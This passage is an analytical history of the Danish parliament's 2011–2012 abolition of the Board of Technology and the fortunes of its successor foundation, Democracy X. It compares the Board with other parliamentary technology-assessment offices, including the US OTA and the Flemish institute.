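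Its effect on the talks is difficult to establish, as it would be for any such project. A Danish panel could address one parliament, whose members might vote on the same question within months. In Copenhagen, delegates from nearly every country negotiated on instructions from their own governments. Citizens' views could influence the outcome only by changing those instructions or by persuading delegates to depart from them, and a researcher would have to trace this country by country. The governments also left Copenhagen without a binding treaty, so there is no new law to compare with what the citizens had asked for. The Board could bring its experience and staff to an international project, but the readers it had spent two decades cultivating were members of the Danish parliament.

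## Why did the Danish parliament abolish the Board in 2012?

In November 2011 the parties in the Folketing agreed to stop funding the Board, and an Act abolished it in June 2012. The minister responsible wrote that criticism of the Board's work had played no part in the decision, and the committee that recommended the closure called that work valuable in the same report.

### The agreement of 15 November 2011

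Parliament's decision began as part of a deal on research funding. On 15 November 2011 the government and five other parties agreed how to distribute the 2012 research reserve, state money that the parties allot to research by negotiation. According to the bill that parliament printed the following February, they raised the reserve by DKK 300 million to DKK 986 million and kept public spending on research and development at 1 per cent of GDP or more. They financed the increase partly by ending the Board's grant.

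The government expected abolishing the Board to save about DKK 10 million a year, which would contribute only about a thirtieth of the increase. In 2012 it would save at most DKK 6 million, because it had set aside 4.5 million to wind up the Board.

The Social Democrats, the Social Liberals and the Socialist People's Party had formed the government the month before. Ritt Bjerregaard, Lone Dybkjær and Steen Gade, who had worked together to create the Board in the 1980s, came from these three parties. The Liberals, the Conservatives, the Danish People's Party, the Liberal Alliance and the left-wing Red-Green Alliance also signed. The Progress Party had proposed abolishing the Board in 1988 and failed, but in 2011 every party in the negotiations accepted its closure as part of a larger package.

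Finn Skriver Frandsen, secretary to parliament's research committee, recorded in *Henvendelser til Folketinget vedr. nedlæggelse af Teknologirådet* (2012) that the minister for research, Morten Østergaard, negotiated the agreement with spokespeople from the eight parties. He noted that the Board's governors then asked to meet the Presidium, which leads the Folketing's work. They learned that they could take part in the ordinary political process after the consultation had ended and the minister had presented a bill, by which time the parties had already committed themselves.

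The Act of 1995 was still in force after the agreement of 15 November 2011, and only a new Act could repeal it. Some later accounts mistakenly date the abolition to that month. The mistake is understandable, because on 17 November Mette Bock of the Liberal Alliance was already asking the minister where he would place the tasks of the Board, "which has now been abolished". Her question appears in Folketinget (2012), an overview of the appeals that parliament received about the closure.

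### The letter from the other assessment offices

On 18 November, eleven directors and senior staff from the EPTA network sent an open letter to the Speaker, Mogens Lykketoft, for all members of parliament (EPTA, 2011). They worked for offices in countries including Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland. They urged parliament to reconsider the closure, warning that it could cut Denmark off from international work on parliamentary technology assessment just as that work was growing.

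There was good evidence that the Board was well regarded abroad. It was leading a €5.4 million project, financed by the European Commission, to establish parliamentary technology assessment in more European countries, especially in the south and east. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits and investigates for Congress, had joined EPTA in 2010, while Denmark held the network's presidency. The International Association for Public Participation had also given the Board an award that year.

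The letter was less useful to a Danish politician who had to choose between the Board and research grants. It described the Board's methods and reputation but didn't name any decision by the Folketing that the Board had improved. A member could agree that other countries admired the Board and still think Denmark had better uses for the money. The signatories also ran similar offices, so they had an interest in showing that such offices were worth funding.

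Within Denmark, 123 university staff, 114 of them at Roskilde University, also supported a statement against the closure. NOAH, the environmental group that had taken part in the gene technology debates of the 1980s, found it doubly ironic that parliament would decide, without involving anybody, to close a body whose purpose was to involve citizens.

The journal *Nature* called the plan "ill-conceived" in an editorial, which Folketinget excerpted in its overview. Although *Nature* was one of the Board's most prominent defenders, it accepted that budget cuts were "unavoidable". It wanted the Board to make up for them by taking on more outside projects, and to serve municipalities and other decision-makers as well as parliament.

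### The consultation

The ministry sent out a draft bill on 23 November and invited responses until 2 January 2012. It received 106 by the deadline and five more later. It summarised them for parliament in a memo, Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser's *Kommenteret høringsoversigt til forslag om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), and acknowledged that most were negative.

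Only one of the 111 responses supported closure. It came from CO-industri, a federation of trade unions in industry, which welcomed the plan because it would secure the research reserve. The ministry sorted the objections under seven headings and showed which respondents had raised each one in an annex, Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser's *Bilag 1*. Most respondents raised several:

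| Point raised | Responses |
|---|---|
| The Board strengthens democracy and explains research to the public | 55 |
| It gives independent and impartial advice | 51 |
| Other countries see it as a model | 48 |
| It has special skills, built up over 25 years | 46 |
| The saving makes poor economic sense | 41 |
| Parliament should have the Board evaluated first | 35 |
| Someone should preserve the skills or take over the tasks | 25 |

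In all, 100 responses fall under at least one heading. The respondents all saw something worth continuing in the Board's work, but not all of them defended the Board as a public body. The entries for the University of Copenhagen, Roskilde University and the universities' joint association fall only under the last heading, on what would happen to the skills and tasks. The Technical University of Denmark and the IT University had no comments. Universities had a lot to gain from a larger research reserve, which may explain why they were much milder than many of their own staff.

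The number 111 also overstates how many separate parties took part, since an American professor responded twice for groups of researchers and a Danish architect appears under two affiliations. But one response from Taiwan had 154 co-signatories. Nearly half of the responses came from abroad, several of them from the Board's partners in European projects. The Danish respondents included trade unions, municipalities, the consumer council, farmers and the national association of engineers. The employers' confederation, which had a seat on the governing board, declined to comment.

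Many critics argued that the DKK 10 million state grant bought more than it seemed to, because the Board brought EU money into Denmark and persuaded outside experts to work unpaid. The minister replied that EU grants could not cover the Board's running costs, partly because the EU usually required the recipient to pay a share. He was right that the Board could not run on EU grants alone. But if the state grant provided that share, ending it could cost Denmark some of the EU money too, which supports the critics' argument.

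### The request for an evaluation

The 35 respondents who wanted an evaluation first objected that Parliament was about to close a 25-year-old institution without any recent assessment of what it had achieved. Dansk Folkeoplysnings Samråd's *Udkast til lovforslag om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2011) proposed delaying the closure until evaluators had found out which activities were worth continuing, and in what setting. The Samråd, an adult education association, nominated one of the Board's governors, so it wasn't neutral. It noted that the main reason for the closure seemed to be the need to finance the research reserve, not that the activities had become unnecessary.

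The Board had asked the research agency for an international evaluation in both 2010 and 2011 because its law was 15 years old. In its response to the consultation, which appears in Folketinget's overview, it proposed holding the evaluation in 2012. It argued that parliament could leave the Act in force, since the parties had agreed only to end the grant. The governors would postpone the Board's own projects, and the secretariat would keep running on outside work and the DKK 4.5 million set aside for winding up the Board. Parliament could then find a new grant for 2013.

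The Board expected an evaluation to support its survival but also to demand changes, so it took a risk by asking for one, especially in 2010, before anybody had agreed to close it. But its proposal depended on the parties being willing to find new funding a year later, and the Board advised them to close it immediately if they had already decided to do so.

The minister rejected the idea, saying that an evaluation would not provide more money for research and could not change the priorities in the agreement on the research reserve. His first point is true, but giving research priority over technology assessment meant judging that the money would do more good there, and an evaluation could have helped parliament make that judgement. His second point is probably right about the politics, since the parties had settled the distribution in November and a good report on the Board would have arrived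 too late to affect it.

### From bill to Act

Østergaard presented the bill on 1 February 2012, and the Folketing first debated it on 9 February. By then the discussion had moved from whether to save the public board to how its staff and projects might continue. In a letter of 20 February, the Board thanked all the parties for supporting its continuation in another form, which it expected to be a private foundation, and welcomed the independence a foundation would have (Teknologirådet, *Anmodning om møde med Udvalget for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser*, 2012).

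But the Board didn't want to become an ordinary consultancy, so it proposed several models for a lasting relationship with parliament. The Folketing could set up its own assessment programme and have the foundation run it, much as the German parliament has a research institute carry out its projects. Members could pass a resolution giving the foundation a special status, or the Presidium could make a cooperation agreement with it.

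The minister would not promise money for any of this. In *Svar på L 79*, Østergaard (2012) told the committee on 2 March that the foundation could work for parliament or the parties if they requested a specific task and paid for it. He said a fixed state grant would contradict the purpose of closing the Board, which was to find money for the research reserve. On 26 March he added that parliament was free to give the foundation a special role within existing rules.

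On the same day he also told the committee that, by an auditor's calculation, the foundation would need up to DKK 3 million on top of the 4.5 million already set aside for it to be likely to survive its first two years (Østergaard, 2012). The extra money would come from a fund for research infrastructure. Closing the Board completely would cost about DKK 1 million more than continuing its activities in a foundation.

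On these figures, the closure saved as little as DKK 3 million in 2012, measured against the 2011 grant of 10.5 million. That is 1 per cent of the increase in the research reserve, so the closure by itself did almost nothing to finance the increase in the year for which the parties had negotiated it. The remaining cost came partly out of money meant for research, and the full saving would come only in later years.

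The research committee discussed the bill at four meetings, asked the minister four questions and heard the Board in person. Its report of 17 April, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), credited the Board with an essential role in gathering knowledge and sharing it between citizens, experts and decision-makers. The committee called the Board's work independent, impartial and innovative, but recommended that the Folketing pass the bill unchanged. The committee's members included Bertel Haarder, who as minister in 1988 had defended his government's decision to improve the Board instead of closing it.

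The committee looked forward to working with the foundation, provided this placed no specific demand on parliament's resources. It promised a further report on the terms of cooperation, so when its members recommended abolishing the Board, they had not yet decided how parliament would work with the Board's successor.

The Queen signed Act no. 559 on 18 June 2012. The Act was published on 19 June and took effect the next day, according to Lovtidende's *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012). It repealed the Act of 1995, transferred the Board's assets and obligations to the ministry, and had the minister dismiss the Board's governors and council. It also removed the Board from the law on the Danish Council of Ethics, which had listed it as a partner. The Council of Ethics stayed open. During the consultation, it had only taken note of the plan to close the Board.

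### The minister's explanation

The minister's reasons hardly changed between November and March. In *Svar på L 79* (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser, 2012), he wrote that the parties wanted more money for research and unfortunately had to set priorities ruthlessly to find it. He called the closure a necessary reallocation, not a criticism of how the Board did its job.

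This explains the timing well, and also how parties from the Red-Green Alliance to the Danish People's Party could agree on the closure without sharing a view of the Board. Each had signed a package worth almost DKK 1 billion. A party that wanted to keep the Board would have had to reopen that package over about 1 per cent of its value, and probably propose another cut.

It doesn't explain why the negotiators chose the Board. Ten million kroner is so small a sum that they could surely have found it elsewhere, or raised the reserve by DKK 290 million instead. One likely reason is that the Board had belonged administratively to the research ministry since 1995, and Folketinget lists its budget line under the same main section of the Finance Act as the fund for research infrastructure. A negotiator looking for research money would therefore have come across the Board early, and moving its grant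 didn't require another minister to give anything up.

This is an inference from the budget. The published papers do not show who first suggested abolishing the Board or where the rest of the DKK 300 million came from. The budget explanation is stronger if the parties closed or cut several small bodies at once. If they abolished only the Board, somebody must have thought it especially dispensable. Notes from the negotiations or interviews with the eight spokespeople could settle the question.

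The minister's second reason was to open up the field. He argued that with the Board gone, others, including private organisations, could take over its activities and apply for EU money as it had done. But the Act of 1995 gave the Board no monopoly and required it to cooperate with other councils. Universities, trade unions and consultancies were already free to assess technologies, so closing the Board gave competitors no new rights, though it might improve their chances of winning paid work.

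The Board objected that most of its work had no buyers. In its letter of 20 February, it said it had been running four to six projects a year on its own initiative, at a total cost of DKK 5 to 6 million. These included hearings for the Folketing and assessments that drew on several disciplines. The Board said there was no programme or fund to which a foundation could apply for such work. It had an interest in saying so, but the minister didn't offer a counterexample. He wrote only that research councils or others could start a programme if they found it worthwhile.

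Parliament could have dealt with a temporary shortage of money by suspending the grant and keeping the Act, as the Board suggested. The Board warned that the move to a foundation was irrevocable, because the state could not take back a private foundation without expropriating it. The government still chose repeal, which suggests that the wish to open the field was a real motive, or at least that the government saw no reason to keep the option of a public board.

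### Horst's explanation: an institution without active supporters

Many Danes had heard of the Board's conferences by the mid-1990s, but the plan to close it did not prompt a popular movement in Denmark to defend it. Horst (2014) argues in *On the weakness of strong ties* that this lack of active support may have been an unintended consequence of the Board's success in becoming an institution.

That could have happened because the Act of 1995 had made the Board permanent, so its supporters no longer had to argue for it every few years. The people who knew it best were officials, researchers and representatives of organisations, while the 14 members of a lay panel were involved only until their conference ended.

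The consultation fits this account fairly well. Few of the roughly 59 Danish responses came from people who signed only as individuals, and the ministry's annex identifies no sender as a former lay panel member. Some of the Danish respondents were former governors or current council members. Some of the support also followed an appeal from the Board, which wrote to its governors and council about the consultation, where to send their responses and what *Nature* had written.

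None of that makes the objections insincere, and it makes sense for an organisation under threat to alert its supporters. Consultations on bills also attract mainly organisations, because those are what ministries invite to respond. Former panellists may have written to newspapers instead, or not heard about the bill. But if even a few dozen of the several hundred citizens who had sat on the panels had written to the ministry, the Board's supporters could have shown that its work mattered to people with no professional connection to it.

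The Board had noticed something similar itself. In 2011 its governors and council reviewed its future and concluded that it should be more visible, do more press work and run longer series of activities on major social challenges. They reached these conclusions before the November agreement, so they weren't making excuses for the closure after the fact.

Horst was an insider at the Board, which gave her knowledge few others had and perhaps a preference for an explanation in which the Board suffered from its success. Klüver (2012) copied the Board's response to the consultation, *Teknologirådets høringssvar*, to her and others, whom he described as its governing board, council and secretariat. She also submitted her own response as a head of department at the University of Copenhagen.

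Her argument explains why closing the Board carried little political risk, but not why anyone wanted to do it. The evidence for a lack of public support is also thin. A survey from 2011 could show how many Danes still knew of the Board and whether they minded losing it. The surveys of 1995 measured only awareness, and people can be aware of an institution without caring about it. A comparison with other permanent bodies would also help. The Council of Ethics also had a basis in law, a similar duty to stimulate debate and 25 years of history, but it survived. If becoming an institution weakens public support, something else must have protected the Council, or nobody needed its funding for other purposes that year.

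### The political turn after 2001

Horst's earlier chapter, *Deliberation, Dialogue or Dissemination*, describes the Board's difficulties as part of a longer political change. She writes that the change of government in 2001 significantly harmed Denmark's deliberative institutions, and that opponents used the Danish tradition of anti-elitism to argue for closing them. While other countries became keener on public engagement after 2000, Denmark moved towards what researchers call the deficit model. On that view, people doubt a technology mainly because they lack knowledge, so scientists should explain it to them better.

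A 2003 law required Danish universities to communicate their research to the public. They were also competing harder for money, staff and students, and Horst argues that science communication was becoming part of how they promoted themselves. If politicians thought public communication meant telling people about research, they could reasonably expect universities to do it and see a separate board as duplication.

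The committee's report of April 2012 contains a trace of this thinking. In it, Folketinget described the Board's work as a distinctive form of research communication. The phrase was meant as praise, but it leaves out much of the Board's task under the Act of 1995. For example, a lay panel that told the government to limit patents on modified crops to five years was judging a policy rather than communicating research results. Members who saw the Board mainly as a communicator of research may have found it easier to move its grant to research itself.

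The Board's income also seems to have fallen under the new government. If Heierbacher's figure for around 2002 is right, the annual grant was about a fifth lower by 2011, even before adjusting for inflation. Budgets for the years in between would show whether the government reduced the grant deliberately or just let it shrink.

But the turn after 2001 does not explain the final decision well. The right-of-centre government kept the Board for ten years. A centre-left government ended the grant within weeks of taking office, and the parties to its left and right agreed. Neither the minister nor the committee used the anti-elitist argument, and both praised the Board for involving citizens.

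The two facts can be reconciled if the debate after 2001 changed what politicians in general expected from such bodies. By 2011 the Social Democrats might no longer have seen a technology board as their own achievement, or as something a modern state obviously needed. To test this, a researcher would have to compare what the same parties said about the Board before and after 2001, in budget debates and on ceremonial occasions. It would also matter whether any of the November 2011 negotiators had worked with the Board.

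### Whether members of parliament needed it

The simplest possibility is that members liked the Board but didn't need it. They had many other sources of advice by 2011, and the minister wrote to the committee that many different actors contribute knowledge to political decisions. Heierbacher had found that parliament did not usually initiate the Board's projects. By 2011, much of the Board's work was for other clients.

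Parliament's actions in 2012 support this explanation better than anything its members said. The Board had offered them several ways to keep a formal tie, and the minister had told them that the decision was theirs. The committee responded with praise but refused to commit any specific resources. It also considered it important that the foundation remain in EPTA. Members evidently saw some benefit in the Board's advice and international contacts, but not enough to set money aside for them at that point.

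Politicians could still have found the Board's work useful. They may undervalue advice that helps every party equally, since no party gains an advantage over its rivals by paying for it. The benefits of early assessment are also easy to miss, because a law that avoids a problem attracts less attention than one that causes a problem. The committee's members also belonged to parties that had signed the agreement in November, so even a member who used the Board's reports every month would have had to oppose their own party's spokesperson to save the Board.

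The reform of 1995 may have made such a member less likely. It ended supervision by members of parliament, which protected the Board from detailed political control but also left no sitting member responsible for it. Project managers continued to organise hearings, seminars and meetings with parliamentary committees, but attending a hearing gives a politician much less reason to fight for an institution than helping to run it does.

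It should be possible to find better evidence. Joss surveyed members about the consensus conferences in the 1990s, but parliament's membership had largely changed by 2011, so his results cannot show what members thought then. Attendance lists from the Board's last hearings would show how many members came and from which parties. Committee minutes might show whether members used the hearings' results afterwards. An evaluation in 2010, when the Board first asked for one, could have collected all this while the staff and politicians involved were still in their posts.

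## What became of the Board without a state grant?

The private foundation that took over from the Board had to earn its income by selling its work. It still operates 14 years later, and its revenue now exceeds the Board's. But the state grant had paid for projects the Board chose itself, including hearings for the Folketing, and the Foundation found no steady replacement for that money.

### A foundation that must find customers

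The Board itself proposed becoming a commercial foundation in mid-January 2012, two months after the parties had agreed to end its grant, according to Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser. A Danish commercial foundation earns money by doing business and spends it on a charitable purpose, according to a March 2013 EPTA country report.

The minister required the Foundation to compete for work, in Denmark and abroad, on the same terms as everyone else. The ministry (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser) ruled out the special status that the state gives its approved technological institutes and its permanent law firm, partly because the Finance Act had no money for the Foundation. The minister thought the consultation responses showed that the Foundation would compete well. This was optimistic, because the respondents had said they valued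 the Board's work but hadn't said they had a budget to buy it.

The start-up money covered two years. In *Aktstykke nr. 65* (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser, 2012), the minister asked parliament's finance committee for DKK 300,000 in capital, the legal minimum, plus up to DKK 3 million, a figure calculated by the auditor. The budget showed losses of about DKK 1 million in 2012 and 2 million in 2013, followed by a profit of about 1.2 million in 2014.

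The finance committee agreed on 11 April. The Board founded its successor, the Foundation, on 23 April, while the Act of 1995 was still in force, so that work could continue without a break. In June the Foundation took over the Board's employees, who were by then under notice.

The draft statutes attached to the request repeat most of the Board's old purposes, including the use of methods that involve individual citizens directly. But they only allow the Foundation to pursue these purposes, whereas the Act required the Board to. The Foundation's main activity is paid work.

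The draft also removed politicians from governance. The research minister had appointed all 11 of the Board's governors but would appoint none of the Foundation's. Instead, a board of representatives, a forum of at least 30 people modelled on the Board's old council, would choose three governors. EPTA would choose one, who had to speak Danish, Swedish or Norwegian, and the staff two. Those six would elect a chair. Frandsen (2012), in *Ny udgave af udkast til vedtægter for ”Fonden Teknologirådet”*, told the research committee on 30 March that a law firm's version had replaced this draft, so the final rules may differ in detail.

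### An arrangement with no money behind it

Politicians repeatedly left the question of the Foundation's tie to parliament to others. In March the minister left it to parliament. Folketinget's *Påtegninger til aktstykker, der er afgjort d. 11/4 2012 i Finansudvalget* (2012) records that in April the finance committee took note of his view that the relationship was a matter for the Board alone. Members who wanted a parliamentary seat among the governors could ask the Board for one.

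The research committee set out a temporary arrangement on 4 September in Folketinget's *Beretning om en midlertidig ramme for et samarbejde med Fonden Teknologirådet* (2012). The committee was mainly concerned with EPTA membership, which required continuing ties to the Folketing. Parliament's two electoral groups, the alliances through which parties share out posts, would each name one member to the Foundation's board of representatives for 2012 and 2013. A committee that wanted the Foundation's help with a study or hearing would discuss it internally, then apply to the Folketing for funding.

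The two members were Jens Henrik Thulesen Dahl of the right-wing Danish People's Party and Per Clausen of the left-wing Red-Green Alliance. Thulesen Dahl had sat on the committee that recommended closing the Board. They held three meetings with Klüver, now the Foundation's director, and its deputy chair Hanne Severinsen, a former member of parliament. Their memorandum, annexed to Folketinget's report of 1 April 2014, concludes that the arrangement for commissioning work had not functioned, for these reasons:

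- The Folketing had no fund or budget line to which a committee could apply.
- The committees' own money, meant for travel and similar costs, was too small to pay for a study.
- Parliament had no procedure for a committee that wanted to set up a project and pay the Foundation to carry it out.

The research committee had therefore told its colleagues to apply for money that parliament had never set aside. The Foundation learned this early from a committee chair, several members and committee secretaries, and looked for other work to survive. The memorandum doesn't mention any committee that applied.

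Money may not have been the only obstacle. In its 2013 country report, EPTA describes a remarkable fall in demand for parliamentary hearings over the previous five years, when the Board still had its grant. It attributes the fall to the sharp left-right division in Danish politics, which had reduced dialogue across parliament and with it the demand for independent assessment. This explanation suits the Foundation because it blames the politicians. Still, if members requested fewer hearings even while a state grant helped pay for them, a new budget line might have gone largely unused.

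When the Foundation applied to charities for project money, members from across the political spectrum wrote letters backing the applications.

### Four ways to pay for work for parliament

Thulesen Dahl and Clausen ranked four ways to continue the relationship after 2013:

| Rank | Model | The two members' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agreement between the Folketing, the government and the Foundation on shared aims, followed by performance contracts with ministries and perhaps with the Folketing | Best for continuity and legitimacy; yearly revision would keep it looking three years ahead |
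| 2 | Money for specific projects in the yearly Finance Act | Useful for a transition or as a supplement, but too little continuity |
| 3 | A service contract directly with the Folketing | Unsuitable, because a fixed contract for advice from a private foundation does not fit parliament's status |
| 4 | A public tender, as in Germany | Workable there, but in Denmark only one bidder could realistically win |

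The objection to a direct contract meant that any steady arrangement between the Foundation and the Folketing needed the government as a third party, and the government had just ended the grant. One reason for the 1995 reform had been that the Folketing should not have institutions directly attached to it, and now the Foundation was also too private for a fixed contract with it.

The objection to a tender also contradicts the minister's case for the market, which was that closing the Board would let others take over its activities. If only one organisation could win a tender for parliamentary assessment, there was not yet any real competition for that work.

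The ranking depends heavily on the Foundation's own view. The Foundation wrote the detailed description of the winning model, and the two members judged a tender partly by whether most of the contract would go to the Foundation. They don't say what the first model would cost. But neither member had an obvious party reason to favour the Foundation, and their account of why committees could not buy its services is specific enough that parliament's administration could have corrected it if it were wrong.

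They asked the research committee to recommend the first of the four models, but it recommended none of them. In the April 2014 report, the committee attached the memorandum as an outline of possible forms of cooperation and said it wanted to secure the Foundation's membership of EPTA. It also wanted to promote cooperation between committees and ministries where this seemed useful, without obliging the government to take part.

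An earlier draft, which the Folketing dated 9 January 2014, had a fourth point. It stressed that the whole Folketing had decided to end the fixed grant, so a committee would have to apply for money case by case, for example to the Folketing. The memorandum had just called almost the same procedure a failure. The committee dropped the point without replacing it.

The Foundation's wish to keep its EPTA membership was therefore hard to fulfil, because full members must have a relationship with their parliament and a funded programme of technology assessment. EPTA had let it keep full membership for 2013 and 2014 while the Danes settled the matter, and the two members had warned that it could not go on representing Denmark without meeting both requirements. EPTA's page on Denmark lists the Foundation as an associate member since 2017. The page does not explain the change, but an obvious possible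 reason is that the Foundation did not meet the requirements for full membership.

### From the Foundation to Democracy X

The two members put the Foundation's 2013 turnover at DKK 9.5 million, mostly from EU projects, compared with just over DKK 20 million for the Board. The lost grant accounts for almost all of the difference. The members thought the Foundation needed about DKK 12 million to break even.

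It passed that level in 2014 and still lost money. The figures below come from companydata.dk, a website that compiles Danish companies' annual reports, and are in millions of kroner:

| Year | Revenue | Result | Equity | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | – |
| 2013 | 10.6 | −0.3 | 1.9 | – |
| 2014 | 13.8 | −0.6 | 1.3 | – |
| 2017 | 12.6 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 17 |
| 2020 | 20.9 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 28 |
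| 2023 | 42.7 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 53 |
| 2024 | 37.0 | −1.6 | 2.8 | 45 |
| 2025 | 33.7 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 41 |

The profit for 2012 conflicts with the memorandum, which reports a deficit that year in line with the budget. Both could be right if the Foundation counted the start-up money as income. Without DKK 3 million from the state, the result would have been a loss of about DKK 1.2 million, close to the budgeted loss.

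The Foundation's revenue overtook the Board's old turnover in 2020, in nominal terms. It rose sharply in 2023, when the Foundation merged with DeltagerDanmark ("ParticipationDenmark"). The sociologist Rune Baastrup had co-founded DeltagerDanmark in 2016, and it worked with municipalities on the green transition, sustainable working life and local communities. Its staff and assets moved into the Foundation, which kept its legal form, and Baastrup became director of the merged organisation. Klüver had stepped down in June 2022, ten years after the Foundation began.

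The Danish Board of Technology's merger announcement, *A large new organization will join citizens and societal actors*, predicted 65 employees and revenue of "5,3M". If that means euros, it is about DKK 39.5 million, slightly less than the organisation took in during 2023. The Foundation changed its name to Democracy X on 6 February 2024.

Revenue has since fallen by about a fifth. Equity at the end of 2025 was only DKK 863,000, equal to about nine days of revenue, and another loss as large as the one in 2024 would exceed it. The loss in 2025 explains less than a third of that year's fall in equity, and the website's summary doesn't explain the rest. The company register lists 55 employees for 2026, compared with 41 in the 2025 accounts, perhaps because the accounts convert part-time staff into full-time positions.

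### Staff, agenda and access to parliament

The Board's skills survived the change best. The Foundation kept all but a few of the Board's staff, and in 2013 it had 16 permanent employees, ten of them researchers or project managers. The network of outside experts and interest groups also survived. The new board of representatives had 38 members, and only two of the people invited did not join, because they could not complete a formal nomination in time.

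The Foundation also used those skills to design and run citizens' assemblies on the future of Europe for the European Commission, the Council and the Parliament, and later to organise citizen panels for the Commission. Critics of the closure had feared that Denmark would lose 25 years of experience in involving citizens, but they were largely wrong.

The Foundation has much less freedom to choose topics than the Board had. The Board's governors could pick a subject and pay for it from the grant. According to EPTA, the Foundation instead holds "thematic meetings" where its representatives and other interested parties identify important projects and then look for funding. The Foundation can propose a topic, but a funder decides whether the project happens. The Foundation planned rules to keep projects independent of their funders. Such rules can protect a project's conclusions, but they can't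 get it funded.

Charities could not replace the state grant. The Foundation had reviewed Danish charitable foundations and sent several applications, but had found only one or two whose aims and practice suited its work. It told the two members that its projects followed EU research calls and charities' priorities, and so did not focus enough on what politicians could use directly.

The draft statutes provided for another source of money: any profit left after building up reserves would pay for new activities within the Foundation's purpose, including public ones. But from 2013 to 2025 the Foundation made a total profit of only about DKK 116,000, on revenue of roughly DKK 288 million. The Board had spent DKK 5 to 6 million a year on projects of its own choice. The Foundation may have paid for some such projects out of current income, which would reduce its reported profit, but the accounts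 suggest it had little money for a programme of the old size.

The Foundation still managed to pursue a few topics of its own. In 2013 it told Thulesen Dahl and Clausen that synthetic biology, automation of production and the future use of land in Denmark were among the subjects that deserved attention. By the time of the merger it could claim to have set the agenda for a national debate on land use. Municipalities and ministries were potential customers for that topic because they have to make decisions about land. Synthetic biology had fewer potential customers in Denmark in 2013, although a parliament might have wanted advice on it before there was a market.

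Democracy X still has contact with parliament, but through individual projects. EPTA writes that these projects often engage Danish parliamentarians. The merger announcement names the EU institutions as clients but not the Danish parliament, and says the new organisation aims to be the preferred partner of public authorities and civil society. In February 2012 the Board had told parliament that it did not want to become an ordinary consultancy. Democracy X has since won a management consultancy tender worth DKK 18.3 million from the joint purchasing service of the Danish state and municipalities.

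## Which other parliamentary technology-assessment offices have lasted, and why?

Most of the offices whose directors protested against the Danish Board's closure still operate. The comparison by Ganzevles and van Est, finished in the year the Board closed, covered 15 countries, regions and EU bodies. EPTA's *Full Members* lists 14 full members, including 11 of those 15. Denmark and the United States are associate members, and Flanders and Italy are no longer listed.

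Under EPTA's *Organisational rules*, a full member must operate in Europe, serve its parliament and have its own budget and secretariat. The American office's status is therefore due to its location rather than any weakness. Being on the list is fair evidence that an office still functions, but not that politicians read its work.

### The offices compared

| Office | Legal basis | Host | Main source of money | Lay participation | State in 2026 |
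|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Board of Technology | Royal resolution, 2000 | None | Trade ministry, NOK 13.0 million (2024) | Citizens' workshops | Active |
| Rathenau Institute, Netherlands | Ministerial decree | Royal academy of arts and sciences | Education ministry | In some projects | Active |
| TA-SWISS | Federal research act | Network of Swiss academies | Federal government, CHF 1.96 million (2025) | Citizens' panels in the past, public events in 2025 | Active |
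| German Bundestag's office | Parliament's rules of procedure | Research institute under contract | Bundestag | Occasional | Active |
| Austrian Institute of Technology Assessment | Institute of the academy | Academy of Sciences | Academy and paid projects | In some projects | Active |
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) | Decision of both Houses | Parliament | Both Houses | Little | Active |
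| French parliamentary office (OPECST) | Act of 1983 | Parliament | Both chambers | Consensus conference in 1998 | Active |
| OTA, United States | Act of 1972 | Congress | Congress, about $22 million (1995) | None | Closed 1995 |
| Flemish institute | Decree of 2000 | Flemish Parliament | Flemish Parliament | Public forum on modified food in 2003 | Closed 2012 |

### The closing of OTA

OTA had better formal protection than most of these offices. It had its own Act, and its governing board included six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the two parties. In November 1994 the Republicans won both chambers of Congress on a promise of smaller government, and they began by cutting Congress's own spending.

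OTA's critics argued that its reports arrived too late to be useful and that Congress could get similar advice elsewhere. Some Republicans also thought it leaned towards the Democrats. Other Republicans disagreed, and one, Amo Houghton of New York, led an attempt to save it. Congress gave OTA only enough money to wind up its work, and it shut on 29 September 1995.

Congress never repealed the Act of 1972, so OTA still exists in law, with no staff and no budget. Its supporters therefore need only an appropriation to bring it back, but Sclove found that none of their many attempts had succeeded by 2010. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to restart OTA, but the final spending act did not include the money.

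The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, took over part of the work. Congress had it do several trial assessments from 2002 and asked it in November 2008 to make technology assessment a permanent function. GAO at first planned one or two studies a year, which Sclove put at less than a tenth of OTA's output. In 2019 it set up a larger team for science advice and technology assessment. A recent GAO project in EPTA's database covers medical wearables, such as sensor watches, and how doctors use them in clinical decisions.

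Congress needs GAO for its audits, so a majority that disliked technology assessment could not easily close the organisation that does it. But GAO has replaced OTA's expert studies without adding lay panels. Sclove noticed that people who wanted OTA back had seldom asked what it had lacked, and he expected the staff of any new congressional office to avoid experiments because they would remember OTA's closure. He proposed a network of universities, science museums and policy institutes outside government instead. That network later held citizens' forums for NASA on its plans for asteroid missions.

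### The closing of the Flemish institute

The parliament of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, set up its institute by decree in 2000. Members of parliament held half the seats on the governing board, and people from science and society held the other half. Ganzevles and van Est classify offices by how far parliament, government, science and society each take part in running them. They put the Flemish institute in a group where parliament, science and society have strong roles but government does not. The only other office in that group was Denmark's "as of 2012", the year the Foundation replaced the Board.

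The Flemish Parliament closed its institute at the end of 2012, apparently to save money, as in Denmark. It kept other small bodies attached to it, including its ombudsman, its children's rights commissioner and its peace institute. An ombudsman handles complaints from citizens, who would notice if nobody answered them, whereas technology assessment has no such daily users. The minutes of the parliament's leadership could show whether members reasoned this way or were dissatisfied with the institute's work.

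No comparable office took its place. EPTA's only Belgian member is now Wallonia, the French-speaking region, as an associate.

The Flemish parliament closed its technology-assessment institute even though members of parliament still sat on the institute's board. This counts against one possible explanation for the Danish closure, that the Board had no defender in 2011 because the 1995 reform had removed members of parliament from its supervision.

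### The German tender

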